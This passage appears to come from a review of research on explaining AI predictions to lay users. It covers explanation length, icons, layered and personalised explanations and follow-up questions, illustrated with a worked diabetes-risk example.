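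Participants rated longer explanations, and those that introduced more concepts, as harder to use, so ratings and response times largely agreed. Lage and colleagues suggest that this agreement may reflect how participants were paid. They were online workers who earned more per hour by answering faster, so they may have disliked whatever slowed them down.

### Icons in place of sentences

Symbols take up less space than sentences, but readers have to learn what they mean. *Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a simulated smartwatch. Forty-four people watched 30-second videos filmed from the point of view of someone wearing smart glasses, and imagined being the wearer. An AI assistant then suggested a next step, such as searching for a cooking video, and participants accepted or dismissed the suggestion.

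Each person tried four versions of the watch. One gave no explanation, and another gave a scrollable free-text explanation. The third always showed four labelled icons for the wearer's presumed goal, activity, location and the object in use. The last showed the same icons automatically when the system's confidence was low, and otherwise only after a tap.

Compared with no explanation, free text added 4.6 to decision time, on-demand icons added 2.7 and permanent icons added 1.9. The paper gives no unit, but these are presumably seconds. Participants also reported less mental effort when reading icons, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale for the permanent version.

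Participants were about half a point less satisfied with the explanation in both icon versions than in free text, though for the permanent icons the difference was just short of statistically significant. In interviews, 31 of the 44 participants said the free text was easy to understand because it sounded like a person talking, and 30 complained that there was too much of it, so at least 17 must have said both. These people wanted shorter text, which is different from wanting symbols. Twenty-three participants found the icons, or the connection between them, hard to understand. That fits the earlier finding about new concepts, because a reader who forgets what an icon stands for has to work it out again.

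People rated their understanding 0.8 to 1.1 points higher with any of the explanations than with none, and the ratings did not differ detectably between explanations. Wang and colleagues did not test what people had understood. The acceptance rate for suggestions was about seven percentage points higher with the permanent icons than with either free text or no explanation. The system had low confidence in half of the suggestions, and the comparison does not show whether the additional acceptances were good decisions. The researchers warn that the added trust may have come from the simplicity of the icons and not from understanding.

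### AI-written text beside a chart

Text can also make a difficult chart easier to understand. In August 2026, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* recruited 128 people to look at seven charts that explained AI predictions on topics such as heart attacks, credit risk and faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart once without text and once with a text written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Half saw the charts without text first. The texts followed a fixed plan: what the AI does, the type of chart, how to read it, what it shows in this case, an example or analogy, and how it helps in practice.

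With the text, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose by 0.26 points. Average perceived understanding rose for 71 people, stayed the same for 24 and fell for 33. Gains were largest for the charts people had found hardest and among people who seldom used explanation tools.

The median time on a page was 21.4 seconds without text and 22.7 seconds with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The text about the circuit board is nearly 200 words long and takes about 50 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, but half of the participants finished that page, including the ratings, in under 15 seconds. They cannot have read the whole text, yet the circuit board had the largest gain in perceived understanding of all seven charts, at 0.53 points.

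One possible reason is that people needed only a glance at the text. It explains that yellow marks the regions that influenced the model most, and a reader who finds that sentence can make sense of the picture. Another is that a fluent text makes people feel informed whether or not they read it. The paper acknowledges that its results fit both explanations. Participants answered no comprehension questions and did not have to find errors in predictions, and the experiment did not measure whether they relied on the predictions appropriately. Even a simple question, such as what the blue areas mean, would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

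Reading times were very different in an earlier run in October 2025, which used the same charts but 63 other participants and texts by an older model, GPT-4o. The median time on a page almost doubled, from 21.4 to 41.1 seconds. For the heart-attack chart it rose from 18.8 to 48.5 seconds, compared with 23.0 to 26.6 in the main experiment. The paper calls this a real discrepancy but doesn't explain it. Both the texts and the participants had changed, so either could be responsible. Perceived understanding rose by 0.43 points in the earlier run, not much more than in the main experiment, despite the much longer time on each page.

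The result for trust is also less certain than the one for perceived understanding. Seeing the same chart with and without text may have encouraged people to rate the two versions differently. When the researchers looked only at the first version each person saw, the gain in perceived understanding was still 0.35, but the gain in trust shrank to about 0.1 and was no longer statistically detectable. That check used half the data and was much less precise, so it does not rule out a real effect on trust.

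### When an explanation has enough detail

Respondents to the stress-app survey asked for detailed explanations as well as quick ones. *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (Ngai, Bradbury and Homm, 2026), a study of a diabetes-risk interface, suggests that people may need a few particular facts rather than longer texts. The researchers recruited 15 people through personal contacts, and most of the participants had a background in science or technology. Participants imagined that a sample patient's data were their own. They saw an estimated risk of type 2 diabetes beside the population average, a chart of how common each level of risk was, and a chart of the inputs that had raised or lowered the estimate. The interface also showed the model's accuracy and limitations, and let participants change the patient's age, weight and smoking status.

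The study compared perceived and measured understanding. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood each part of the interface, then answered questions about it aloud, which the researchers scored. For example, they explained in their own words what the estimated risk meant, and said whether the estimate would go up or down if the patient smoked. On the risk display, six of the nine people with complete scores did better than they had thought, and on the adjustable inputs eight of nine did.

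The IVF study found the opposite, with perceived understanding higher on average than comprehension. Neither result is strong. Ngai and colleagues ran no statistical test because they had so few scores, and one participant did much worse than their own rating. The two scales are also hard to compare because participants rated their own confidence while researchers judged their answers, and stricter marking could have reversed the finding. The study shows more clearly where participants got stuck.

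Some users did not know that "T2D" stood for type 2 diabetes. Others could not tell whether the percentage was the chance that the patient already had diabetes or would develop it later. One asked whether the percentage covered the next ten years, a lifetime or some other period. Another said the accuracy figures were hard to interpret without knowing what the risk measured. The interface gave plenty of detail, including two further measures of the model's errors, but it lacked a sentence such as "This is your chance of developing type 2 diabetes in the next ten years." Such a sentence would have taken a few seconds to read and might have made the rest of the screen more useful.

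Medical abbreviations further down caused similar problems. One participant disliked having to search separately for what the inputs meant. Another understood the chart of risk factors, but "not at first glance", because they were not used to that type of chart. A familiar bar chart comparing the patient's risk with the average caused less trouble. Ngai and colleagues recommend common chart types, with a worked example wherever a less common one is necessary.

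Participants also lacked an explanation when the model behaved strangely. The estimated risk sometimes rose when they lowered the patient's weight, and smoking sometimes made no difference. Participants who noticed this trusted the tool less. Ngai and colleagues point out that the interface changed weight but kept related values such as cholesterol fixed. This could produce combinations unlike any in the model's training data, where its predictions are unreliable. They suggest explaining counterintuitive results to users. These explanations should include a warning that the prediction may be wrong, because a plausible reason for the rise alone could lead users to dismiss a justified doubt.

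Research on how much detail explanations should give has produced conflicting results. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Cheng and colleagues in which fuller explanations of how a model works improved people's test results but could overwhelm them and lower their perceived understanding. Later work with similar explanations found the opposite effect, a difference researchers have attributed to the topic, which was finance instead of university admissions. Preferences are also an unreliable guide to format. Szymanski and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found that laypeople preferred visual explanations but performed better with text.

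More detail can also affect whether people accept a prediction. Lage and colleagues summarise research by Bussone and colleagues (2015) on decision support for clinicians, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led to overreliance. Short or missing explanations avoided overreliance but lowered trust. Clinicians may have treated the amount of detail as a sign of quality. If so, designers who add detail should check that readers use it to judge the prediction.

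### Layered explanations

A layered explanation starts with a short version and offers more detail on request. This seems to satisfy users who want quick comprehension as well as those who want sufficient detail, because hurried readers can stop early and others can continue. The experts interviewed for *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* also saw layering as a way to keep explanations faithful. A plain summary simplifies what a model did, but readers can check it against the details.

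Designers can present explanations in layers of increasing detail. The planned version of the healthcare-review system would begin with a plain-language reason for the classification. Users could then open the review passages that influenced it, followed by a ranking of the factors by importance. The system would fetch these further layers only on request, so the first would appear quickly. The survey respondents did not try this design, and the researchers have yet to test it.

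Content can also be divided by topic. For *Better Together?*, Schmude and colleagues wrote 36 questions and answers about the Austrian system for predicting job-seekers' chances of employment. They sorted the questions into data, system details, usage and context, and then into subtopics and levels of detail. Someone who cares about responsibility can then read about it in depth without first reading about the training data. But readers have to choose where to start, which is difficult for people who do not know what they are missing.

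Forty-three people with little knowledge of AI used these explanations to solve tasks and decide whether an employment agency should adopt the system. Twelve worked alone and the rest worked in eight focus groups. Those who worked alone read the explanations in more depth and did better on the tasks, but they missed having others to talk to. The groups used the explanations to build a shared understanding and find arguments for and against the system. The study shows that novices can work with such explanations, but not whether the layers helped, because everyone had the same layered material. Sessions lasted an hour or more, far longer than a patient is likely to spend on a risk estimate.

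### Three versions of one explanation

The diabetes example shows what a designer has to decide. The first layer might read:

> You have an estimated 31% chance of developing type 2 diabetes in the next ten years. The average for people who use this tool is 12%. Your weight raises your estimate the most.

This takes under ten seconds to read. It names the disease in full, makes clear that the risk lies in the future, and gives a period, which are the points that confused participants in the study by Ngai and colleagues. It leaves out the other inputs and the values the tool used for them. It also gives no sign of how reliable the estimate is. A second layer could add the inputs:

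> Your estimate starts from the average of 12%. Your weight (98 kg) adds 9 points and your age (56) adds 6. Smoking adds 5, because your record lists you as a current smoker. Your exercise takes off 1 point. These points show how the tool arrived at 31%, but not how much your risk would fall if you lost weight or stopped smoking.

A reader can now check the values and is less likely to mistake the points for advice. The text still omits where the tool's data came from, whether its past estimates were right, and how it calculated the points. These could go in a third layer:

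> The developers used ten years of records from 40,000 adults aged 40 to 69 who did not have diabetes at the start. They left out people who took steroid tablets. When they checked the tool on new records, about 30 in every 100 people with an estimate near 31% developed diabetes. To calculate the points, the tool adds your details one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes.

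Even from this version, readers cannot learn whether they will be among the 30, what losing weight would achieve (the tool has no information about causes), or what to do next. A much longer text about the same model would not answer the first two questions, so the designer would need to find other evidence or state the limits openly.

### Facts in the wrong layer

The three versions run from simple to technical, which is the usual order, but a technical fact can be the most important one for a particular reader. If the tool still lists a former smoker as a smoker, the second layer shows the mistake, but someone who reads only the first will learn that their weight matters most and have no reason to suspect an error. Even a reader who spots the mistake could not correct the estimate by subtracting 5 points, because the tool might weigh the other inputs differently for a non-smoker. The tool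 would have to recalculate the estimate.

A user who takes steroid tablets is worse off, because these medicines can raise blood sugar and the developers had no such people in their data. The 31% figure may be much too low for this user, but the only warning is one sentence in the third layer. The first layer looks as trustworthy to this user as to anyone else and gives no reason to read on.

People often don't open further layers, and may not know they exist. When Juneja and colleagues held their interviews in September 2022, Google and Bing already offered extra information about each search result, Google behind three dots and Bing behind a light bulb. None of the 12 participants had known about either feature, although they all searched the web every day. Once they had seen the features, they liked having the option, but one found the information "so deeply layered" that they doubted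 they would ever have come across it. Some of it was also too obvious to be worth the effort, such as Google's statement that a result suited users in the United States.

Studies can hide how often users would skip the details. Ngai and colleagues asked their participants to click every button in the diabetes interface and made sure they saw the page on the model's limitations. This is a reasonable way to test whether people understand a page, but it cannot show how many would have opened it at home. The researchers also worry that users who see a green result may decide that all is well and skip the details, so they suggest a scale with more colours than red and green.

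One remedy is to have the system determine when to open a layer. Wang and colleagues tested on-demand icons that appeared automatically when the system's confidence was low. Unlike permanent icons, these did not reliably increase trust in the suggestions or satisfaction with them compared with no explanation. Thirty participants disliked the extra effort the on-demand icons required, such as tapping to open them. Confidence is also a poor signal in the two diabetes cases. The tool could assign full confidence to an estimate based on an outdated smoking record, and it would have no information about steroid tablets unless it prompted the user for it.

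For these cases a designer could sort facts by their consequences. Anything that could make the estimate wrong for this reader belongs in the first layer, even if its origin is technical. The diabetes tool could ask whether the reader takes steroid tablets before it gives a figure, and show the warning only to people who answer yes. It could add the line "Based on your record as a current smoker" under the 31%, which would take most readers a second or two to read. The explanation of how the tool averages the points can stay in the third layer, because few readers would act differently after reading it.

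Moving every caveat into the first layer would make it slow to read again. To decide which ones to move, a designer could show people only the first layer and ask what the percentage refers to, which facts about them the tool has used, and when they would not rely on it. If readers get an answer wrong and the mistake would change what they do, the missing fact should move up. Satisfaction ratings would not reveal these mistakes, because readers who never learn about the steroid exclusion can't be dissatisfied that it was left out.

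## Personalised content

With personalised content, two users with the same estimate can see different explanations. For example, the diabetes tool could ask about steroid tablets and warn only the people who take them. Some users who ask for personalisation want an explanation about their own data, such as their history or how they compare with the average. Others want an explanation whose content, wording and format suit what they know and what they want to do.

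For the user with a 31% risk, an explanation about their own data might read:

> Your estimate is 31%, up from 28% last year. Your recorded weight has risen from 94 kg to 98 kg since then. The average estimate for people who use this tool is 12%.

Every user could receive these four sentences with different numbers in them. The tool already has the numbers, as long as it stores last year's record. An adapted explanation changes the text as well. A nurse checking her own risk might see this version:

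> Ten-year risk of type 2 diabetes: 31% (user mean 12%). Weight +9, age +6, current smoker +5, exercise −1.

Someone who finds percentages difficult might see this one:

> Out of 100 people with an estimate like yours, about 31 develop type 2 diabetes within ten years. For the average user, the figure is about 12. Your weight raises your estimate the most.

To choose between the last two, the tool needs information about the reader that may have nothing to do with their diabetes. The two kinds of personalisation also fail differently. An outdated record puts a false fact on the screen, which a careful reader can spot. If the tool picks the wrong version for the reader, every fact may be correct, but the reader gets too much detail, too little or the wrong format, and never sees the version that would have suited them.

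### The stress-app survey

The requirement that explanations should fit their recipient comes from a survey by Weitz and colleagues. They recruited 92 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online jobs, and paid them $4 for about half an hour. Participants were 24 to 70 years old, and 64.1% had a university degree. Half used health apps at least once a week, and 95.7% already had a positive attitude towards AI.

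Participants first chose between two versions of the app. One judged stress from a photo of the user's face, and the other used data such as heart rate, sleep and calendar entries. 88% of participants chose the data version. They then saw the inputs for an imaginary person, decided whether that person was stressed, and wrote down how they would explain their decision to someone else. After that, they rated the three mock-ups of interactive explanations. One let users adjust the inputs, one sized each input by its influence, and one let users ask the app questions.

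Most participants (72.8%) preferred an explanation with many details to one with few, and 68.5% liked an explanation that compared the user with the average. The second group wanted to see the user's own data in context, but the result doesn't show which average they wanted. The diabetes user is 56, and a comparison with other people of that age would probably look less alarming than one with all users.

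The researchers also asked how long people would spend on understanding an explanation. Only 6.5% would stop within a minute, while 30.4% would spend up to two minutes, 32.6% between two and five, and 30.4% even longer. These answers probably overstate the time people would spend when busy, because participants in the stress-app survey had no real prediction about themselves to act on and nothing else to get done. In the chart experiment in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, the median time per page was just over 20 seconds.

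Participants then rated how likely they would be to ask themselves four questions: why they got this prediction, how the system came up with it, why they did not get another one ("why not?"), and what they would have to change to get a different one. All scored significantly above the middle of the scale except "why not?", which scored almost exactly in the middle. People were therefore indifferent to it, although it is a central question in design theory.

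The paper's correlations are narrower than its abstract's claim that demographics and personality affect explanation preferences. Older participants were willing to spend more time on an explanation (0.24), as were those who were comfortable with technology (0.27). Extraverted people (0.22) and people open to new experiences (0.23) were willing to spend more time if they could ask questions. Neither personality nor affinity for technology correlated with wanting more detail or a comparison with the average, so knowing a user's personality would have given an interface no basis for deciding what to show them.

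From the answers, Weitz and colleagues built three personas, which are fictional users that stand for groups of real ones:

- Anni, the power user, tracks her health, wants precise and detailed explanations, and will put in effort to get them.
- Karl, the casual user, wants an overview he can take in quickly, and finds asking questions slow and indirect.
- Michael, the sceptical user, worries about what the app does with his data and shares more only as his trust grows.

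The personas are a useful reminder that one design will not please everybody, but the evidence for them is thin. The researchers grouped people by their reasons (dependability, usability or privacy) for preferring the photo or the data version of the app, then looked for differences in what each group said about explanations. Someone can distrust face photos and still want a quick overview, so Michael and Karl could easily be the same person. The three groups also appeared to describe the mock-ups in similar terms. Anni's group rated the "why", "how" and "why not" questions higher than the others, but the groups were about equally interested in what would change the prediction. No group tried an explanation designed for its persona.

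Weitz and colleagues add a warning from their earlier work. In a pilot for a study of a dialogue system, users said they wanted extensive, detailed explanations, but in the main study users soon found them annoying because they repeated information and got in the way of the task. The 72.8% figure may reflect a similar wish, which people would revise after a week with the app.

### Tailor-made explanations and differing opinions

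Both meanings of personalisation came up in the focus groups by Haque and colleagues. Thirty people aged 19 to 35, mostly students, joined five online discussions about recommended products, homes and films. Some requests concerned the participants' own data, such as one participant's suggestion of a chart showing the browsing history behind a recommendation. Another participant did not want recommendations "just because one of my siblings was window shopping from my laptop", a case where an explanation based on the user's history would be using the sibling's browsing.

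Other participants wanted to adapt the explanation, mostly by making the changes themselves. They asked to choose whether an explanation appeared, how much it contained and what form it took, and to tell the system when it was wrong. They also wanted non-technical language, but if nearly every user wants this, one well-written text would be enough, without any adaptation. One participant wanted a consistent format across a website because a mixture of visualisations would be confusing. An interface that switched between charts and text according to its latest prediction about the user would create this problem.

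Drzyzga (2026), in *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reports a German survey that he first presented at a conference in 2023. In it, 179 students on online degree programmes rated, from 1 to 5, how much twelve features of AI systems that make recommendations mattered to them. The universities had not yet built their planned dashboard, which would include forecasts about each student's progress, so the students answered in general terms.

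The median rating was 4 for ten of the twelve features, including setting preferences in advance, adding information the system lacks, and asking follow-up questions. An explanation of the criteria behind a result had a median of 5. Students cared least about whether a result matched their own view of themselves, with a median of 3, and 26 of them gave no rating. Drzyzga reports that opinions often varied widely around these medians. For example, some students did not consider explanations tied to their situation important at all.

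This spread is a reason to doubt that one explanation suits everyone, but it does not show how explanations should differ. Drzyzga suggests that students may have differed in technical knowledge or past experience, or may have had different ideas of what an "explainable" system is. In the last case, two students with the same needs could have given different ratings because they imagined different dashboards.

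### How a system adapts an explanation

An adaptive interface collects information about the user, stores it, uses it to choose what to show, and checks whether the choice worked. Weitz and colleagues based their persona template partly on four kinds of information from a framework by Schneider and Handali. The table applies these four kinds to the diabetes tool.

| Input | What the tool needs to know | What it could change |
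|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Does the user understand "ten-year risk"? | Define the term or leave the definition out |
| Decision information | Which facts does the user want for the decision? | Show the inputs they can change, or how accurate the tool is |
| Preferences | Does the user like charts, text or both? | Switch the format |
| Purpose | Is the user checking for errors or preparing to see a doctor? | List the recorded values, or give a one-page summary |

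The inputs can conflict. For example, a user may prefer a short text but want to check for errors, which requires a full list of values.

An explanation tool can ask users about themselves, infer their characteristics or let them choose their own settings. Asking takes effort, and *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) points out that a long questionnaire is worthwhile only for a system people use repeatedly, which few explanation systems for laypeople are. Short tests are quicker but less reliable. Weitz and colleagues used a ten-item personality test with two statements for each of five traits. For agreeableness and conscientiousness, answers to the paired statements agreed so poorly that the researchers dropped both traits from the analysis.

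Inferring what users need avoids having to ask them, but even people find it difficult. Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues, in *Perception and Consideration of the Explainees' Needs for Satisfying Explanations*, observed nine people explaining the board game Quarto to someone else. The explainers started with the pieces and rules. Many struggled to anticipate that their listeners would also want to know the point of a move, such as why they should hand the opponent a particular piece, and noticed this need only when the listener asked. A tool that has to infer needs from clicks alone will probably miss more, since these explainers were teaching a simple game and could see the listener's face.

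Letting users set the explanation themselves, as Haque's participants wanted, avoids guesswork about what suits them but assumes that they know. *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues, 2024) describes a music study whose participants were poor at judging which kind of justification would persuade them most. Newcomers also have to learn what counterfactuals and feature attributions are before they can choose between them.

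A user model is a system's record of what it has learned or assumed about a user. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes an elaborate one for COMPASS, a system that explains work plans for teams of robots and people on building sites and farms. COMPASS cannot observe a user's attention or understanding, so it stores probabilities for both. It combines these with the user's role and past feedback to choose a level of detail, tone and format, then instructs a language model to write the explanation accordingly.

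COMPASS estimates how likely users are to accept an explanation format by adding 1 to the number of past acceptances and dividing by the total number of responses plus 2. The added numbers keep the estimate away from 0% or 100% when there is little feedback. In a worked scenario, AI experts had accepted explanations in paragraphs 29 times and rejected them 8 times, which gives 30/39, or 77%. After further feedback brought the totals to 34 acceptances and 57 rejections, the estimate fell to 35/93, or 38%, and COMPASS switched to step-by-step lists.

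The scenario also shows how a user model can go wrong. The expert who received the list had not rejected any paragraphs; the system had applied other experts' feedback to everyone in the group. When the same expert later logged in after a long working day, the system assumed lower attention and shortened the explanation to bullet points. A tired engineer may welcome that, but one about to approve a risky plan may especially need the details. Because the system optimises for acceptance, it could also learn to produce explanations that people like but misread.

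**Choosing the content.** Adaptation assumes that the system has sound reasons to choose from. In her doctoral thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) applied five explanation methods to models that predict how students will do in online courses. The methods systematically gave conflicting explanations for the same students and models. Expert educators found the explanations useful for deciding what to do, but disagreed about which to trust. If one method ranked weight first for the diabetes user and another ranked age first, a tool that picked whichever the reader preferred could give two people with identical records different reasons for the same 31%. It would be safer to settle on a faithful explanation first, then adapt only its wording and how much of it to show.

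**Choosing the words and format.** Language models can easily write a separate text for each reader, but that text may not suit the reader. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) cites Said's finding that language models tend to give more detail than users can handle. It also describes an experiment by Okoso and colleagues with six tones, such as humorous and formal, in which the effect of tone depended on the subject matter and the user.

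Vázquez and colleagues asked raters whether explanations were written for AI experts, for specialists in finance or administration, or for non-experts. Raters identified the intended reader only about 50% to 62% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The test was harder than normal use because the researchers had combined every type of reader with every level of detail, tone and format. Some explanations for non-experts were therefore long and technical, and raters could reasonably mistake them for expert texts.

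User ratings are the easiest way to check a personalised explanation, but they can favour versions that don't improve understanding. In *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (2025), students rated a system's performance much higher with a language model's explanations than with a teacher's (a difference of 0.96 standard deviations), but scores on the scale for understanding the system hardly differed. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) measured learning and found that highly rated explanations from a language model gave people no advantage over working things out alone. An interface that adapted to ratings would have kept these explanations. Shorter texts by experts, which focused on the main rule, did help learners who had started with higher scores. That comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that prior knowledge can determine who benefits from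 an explanation.

### User characteristics and understanding

Adapting explanations to a characteristic such as age or personality makes sense only if it affects how people respond to them. Nimmo and colleagues looked for such effects in 149 people recruited online. Participants worked for a fictional social media company and had 20 minutes to review up to 100 comments that an AI system had labelled toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, the interface highlighted the ten most influential words and charted their weights. Participants could correct the label or the weights.

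Afterwards, participants rated their trust and their understanding, and answered 12 questions about the system for up to 15 points. The researchers tested whether age, gender, experience with AI or any of five personality traits predicted the results. Only age and openness to new experiences predicted scores on the questions, with older and more open participants scoring lower. In the analysis with personality traits, each extra year of age went with 0.055 fewer points, so a 60-year-old would score about 1.7 points lower than an otherwise similar 30-year-old. The six predictors in that analysis together accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores.

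Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and that personalising by fine-grained characteristics may be a "rabbit hole". They doubt their result for openness because they used the same ten-item personality test as Weitz and colleagues, which measures openness less robustly than longer tests. Experience with AI had no detectable effect, but nearly all participants rated theirs between 1 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. With so few experienced users to compare with beginners, the study provides little evidence about the difference between a patient and a data scientist.

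The study also did not test adaptation. Everyone saw the same kind of explanation, so the results show only who did well with highlighted words and bar charts. Extraverts and introverts might score equally with these but benefit differently from another kind of explanation. Nimmo and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of age does not show what designers should change for older users.

In their results, the correlation between perceived and measured understanding was 0.01, practically zero. This matters for any system that adapts to feedback. If the interface had simplified its explanations for people who said they didn't understand, it would have been no more likely to reach those with low scores than if it had picked users at random.

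Wardatzky and colleagues reviewed 124 papers on explanations for recommendations, published between 2017 and 2022 and covering 158 user studies, to look for effects of user characteristics. Researchers recorded participants' age in 114 studies but analysed its effect in only four. They recorded gender in 105 and analysed its effect in seven. Thirty-one papers reported 165 findings on whether some characteristic changed the effect of an explanation, but the findings were spread over so many combinations that the reviewers could not establish which characteristics matter.

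The most studied personality trait was need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys mental effort. Six papers tested it and mostly found no effect, though results were mixed for transparency and for how good people thought the explanation was. The review could not combine the results statistically because the studies measured such different things, so the many small null results are weaker evidence than one large null result would be. The participants were also rather similar. Most studies reported an average age between 20 and 40, and of the 7,646 people whose country was known, 3,381 lived in the United States. Differences that depend on old age or little schooling would hardly show up in such samples.

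### Trials of adapted explanations

Cristina Conati's group at the University of British Columbia tested whether adapting explanations helps by adapting them for some users of a tutoring program and comparing the results. The program teaches students an algorithm for solving constraint satisfaction problems, which involve finding values that obey a set of rules. It gives hints based on how students work, and they can open up to six pages explaining why they received a hint and how the program chose it.

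An earlier study by the group, *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), found that students with a low need for cognition paid less attention to the explanations than students with a high need. Students low in conscientiousness learned more when explanations were available, but highly conscientious students did not benefit. Students low in both traits therefore seemed likely to skip explanations that would have helped them.

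*Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024) describes a version designed for these students. The first explanation page opened automatically beside each hint, and a message encouraged anyone who closed it within 27 seconds to keep reading. A control group had to click a button to see the same explanations. The researchers recruited 39 students who scored low on both traits. They excluded three in the adapted group who had never received a hint, which left 20 in that group and 16 in the control group.

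Only seven of the 16 control students opened an explanation. In the adapted group, 14 of 20 went beyond the page that opened by itself. Eye-tracking showed that the adapted group looked at explanations for an average of 34.1 seconds per hint, compared with 6.6 seconds in the control group. The message had little effect, since seven of the ten students who saw it dismissed it. Between tests taken before and after the session, the adapted group gained 70% of the points still available to them and the control group 20%, excluding one outlier from each group.

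This is a difference of 2.88 standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the adapted group outscored more than 99% of the control group. An effect of this size from half a minute's reading per hint is hard to believe, and a sample of 34 could easily exaggerate it. Students who paid more attention did tend to learn more (a correlation of 0.5), so some real benefit is plausible. Students in the adapted group also felt they understood the hints better, although they tended to find the explanations more confusing and distracting.

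A more basic limitation is that everyone in the trial had the two traits, so it cannot show whether the page should open automatically only for such students. Other students might also have learned more if it had opened for them, in which case the program could show it to everyone without a personality test. If it distracted conscientious students, adaptation would be worthwhile.

Bahel and colleagues also summarise earlier trials. Hostetter and colleagues worded a tutor's one-sentence explanations differently for students who wanted to learn and students who wanted to finish quickly, and this improved learning. Millecamp and colleagues adapted explanations of song recommendations and found that people with little musical knowledge preferred text alone, while those low in openness preferred added graphs. Kim and colleagues showed explanations at two levels of detail to people with a speech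 impairment and to their clinicians. The patients preferred less detail and the clinicians preferred more. It is usually clear whether a health tool is addressing a patient or a doctor, so the tool could adjust the level of detail without profiling anyone.

The clearest evidence for adapting explanations to individuals comes from *Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku, November 2026), which changed only the order of the sentences. First, 122 people read about four services, such as a phone plan and a meal-kit delivery, and wrote down how they interpreted the information. Software recorded which of six topics, including price, travel and availability, each person wrote about, how prominent each topic was, and which topics appeared together.

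Participants later read explanations for four recommended activities: a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert. Each explanation had six sentences, one per topic. A simple rule put the topics most prominent in a person's own writing first, and moved two topics next to each other if the person had often mentioned them together. Each participant saw one explanation in the order based on their own writing, one in another participant's order, one in an order based on everyone else's average, and one that a language model had arranged using the participant's profile. After each explanation disappeared, participants answered two questions about it.

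| Order of the sentences | Correct answers |
|---|---:|
| The participant's own | 86.5% |
| Chosen by a language model from the participant's profile | 73.0% |
| Another participant's | 66.0% |
| Average of the other participants | 63.9% |

The differences between the participant's own order and each of the other three were all statistically significant. The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times as high with people's own order as with another participant's, a comparison the tutoring trial lacked. Both orders came from the same rule and contained the same sentences, so the benefit must have come from the match between the order and the reader. The average order, which was the same for everyone, did no better than another participant's.

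The order had no reliable effect on whether people said they would accept the recommendation. That is reassuring, because an adaptation that made people agree more often without understanding more would encourage overreliance. Munduku mentions earlier experiments by Tintarev and Masthoff in which personalised explanations increased satisfaction but led to worse decisions.

The questions tested what participants remembered about an activity, such as its price or conditions, not how the system had chosen it. For the diabetes tool, the equivalent would be remembering that smoking added 5 points, which is useful but does not show that someone understands what the points mean. Each profile also required four written answers, far more than most people would give for a risk estimate. The language model, Mistral-7B, was small, so its lower score does not show how well current models would do.

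These results may be compatible with the null results of Nimmo and colleagues. Age and personality are only loosely related to the task of reading an explanation, whereas Munduku's profiles recorded how each person had handled the same kinds of information before. Past behaviour in a similar task may be a better guide for personalisation. The evidence so far comes from one experiment with volunteers from lecture halls, social media and a doctoral students' group, and the size of the effect is surprising for a text of about 75 words. Another team would need to repeat the experiment, preferably with explanations of predictions.

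There is less evidence on texts that language models write for individual readers. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, everyone received the same texts, including the people new to explanation tools, who gained most. Perceived understanding rose for all seven charts, so showing the text to every user may work as well as identifying newcomers. Vázquez and colleagues did adapt the text in a study of 32 people, who read an explanation, chose the detail, tone and format they preferred, and received a new version. The researchers then asked whether the new version was better and whether it had helped participants understand. People who have just chosen the settings are likely to say yes, and the researchers did not test what participants had understood. A more informative study would have given some participants a version with somebody else's settings, without telling them, and then asked everyone the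 same questions about the plan.

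## Follow-up questions

A system that adapts an explanation has to infer what the reader is missing, and it has less to infer if the reader can ask follow-up questions. Many participants in the stress-app and German student surveys liked the idea of asking such questions, but they had no working system to try.

In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people who already worked with explanations and had used feature attributions. Fourteen were doctors who also did research and used explanations to study models that diagnose disease. The other 12 were policy researchers who studied models of financial decisions, such as loan approvals. When asked what they disliked about feature attributions, 24 said they could not follow up on an explanation and 23 said they could not ask their own questions. One found it "extremely frustrating" to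 get only one explanation per prediction.

When asked what a dialogue with a model should offer, 23 respondents wanted the system to keep the context and allow follow-up questions. After asking about smoking, for example, a user of the diabetes tool could type "and if I also lost 10 kilos?" without repeating the first question. Twenty-four wanted to stop writing commands, 24 wanted to know how accurate the explanation was, and 21 wanted answers in real time.

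The sample is small. All 26 interviewees were researchers who regularly used explanation software, and none spoke as a patient or a loan applicant. Some of their wishes, such as no longer having to write commands, would mean little to a layperson. Their complaints did come from experience, and 24 of the interviewees brought up dialogue before the interviewer did. But the system they described did not exist yet, so they could ask for it without giving anything up.

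### Menus, adjustable inputs and free text

An interface can take questions through a menu, inputs that the user can change, or a text box. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, built versions of all three for a model that judges loan applications. In their menu-driven chatbot, users first choose a topic: the advice on this applicant, the advice on a changed application, or the general effect of one input. They then pick a question, such as which inputs influenced the prediction most. Every question on the menu has an answer because the designers started from the explanations they could produce, but users can't ask anything else.

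Users can answer "what if" questions directly by adjusting a tool's inputs. A user of the diabetes tool could switch "current smoker" to "no" and watch the estimate change. But they could not learn whose records the developers used or what the percentage means by adjusting inputs.

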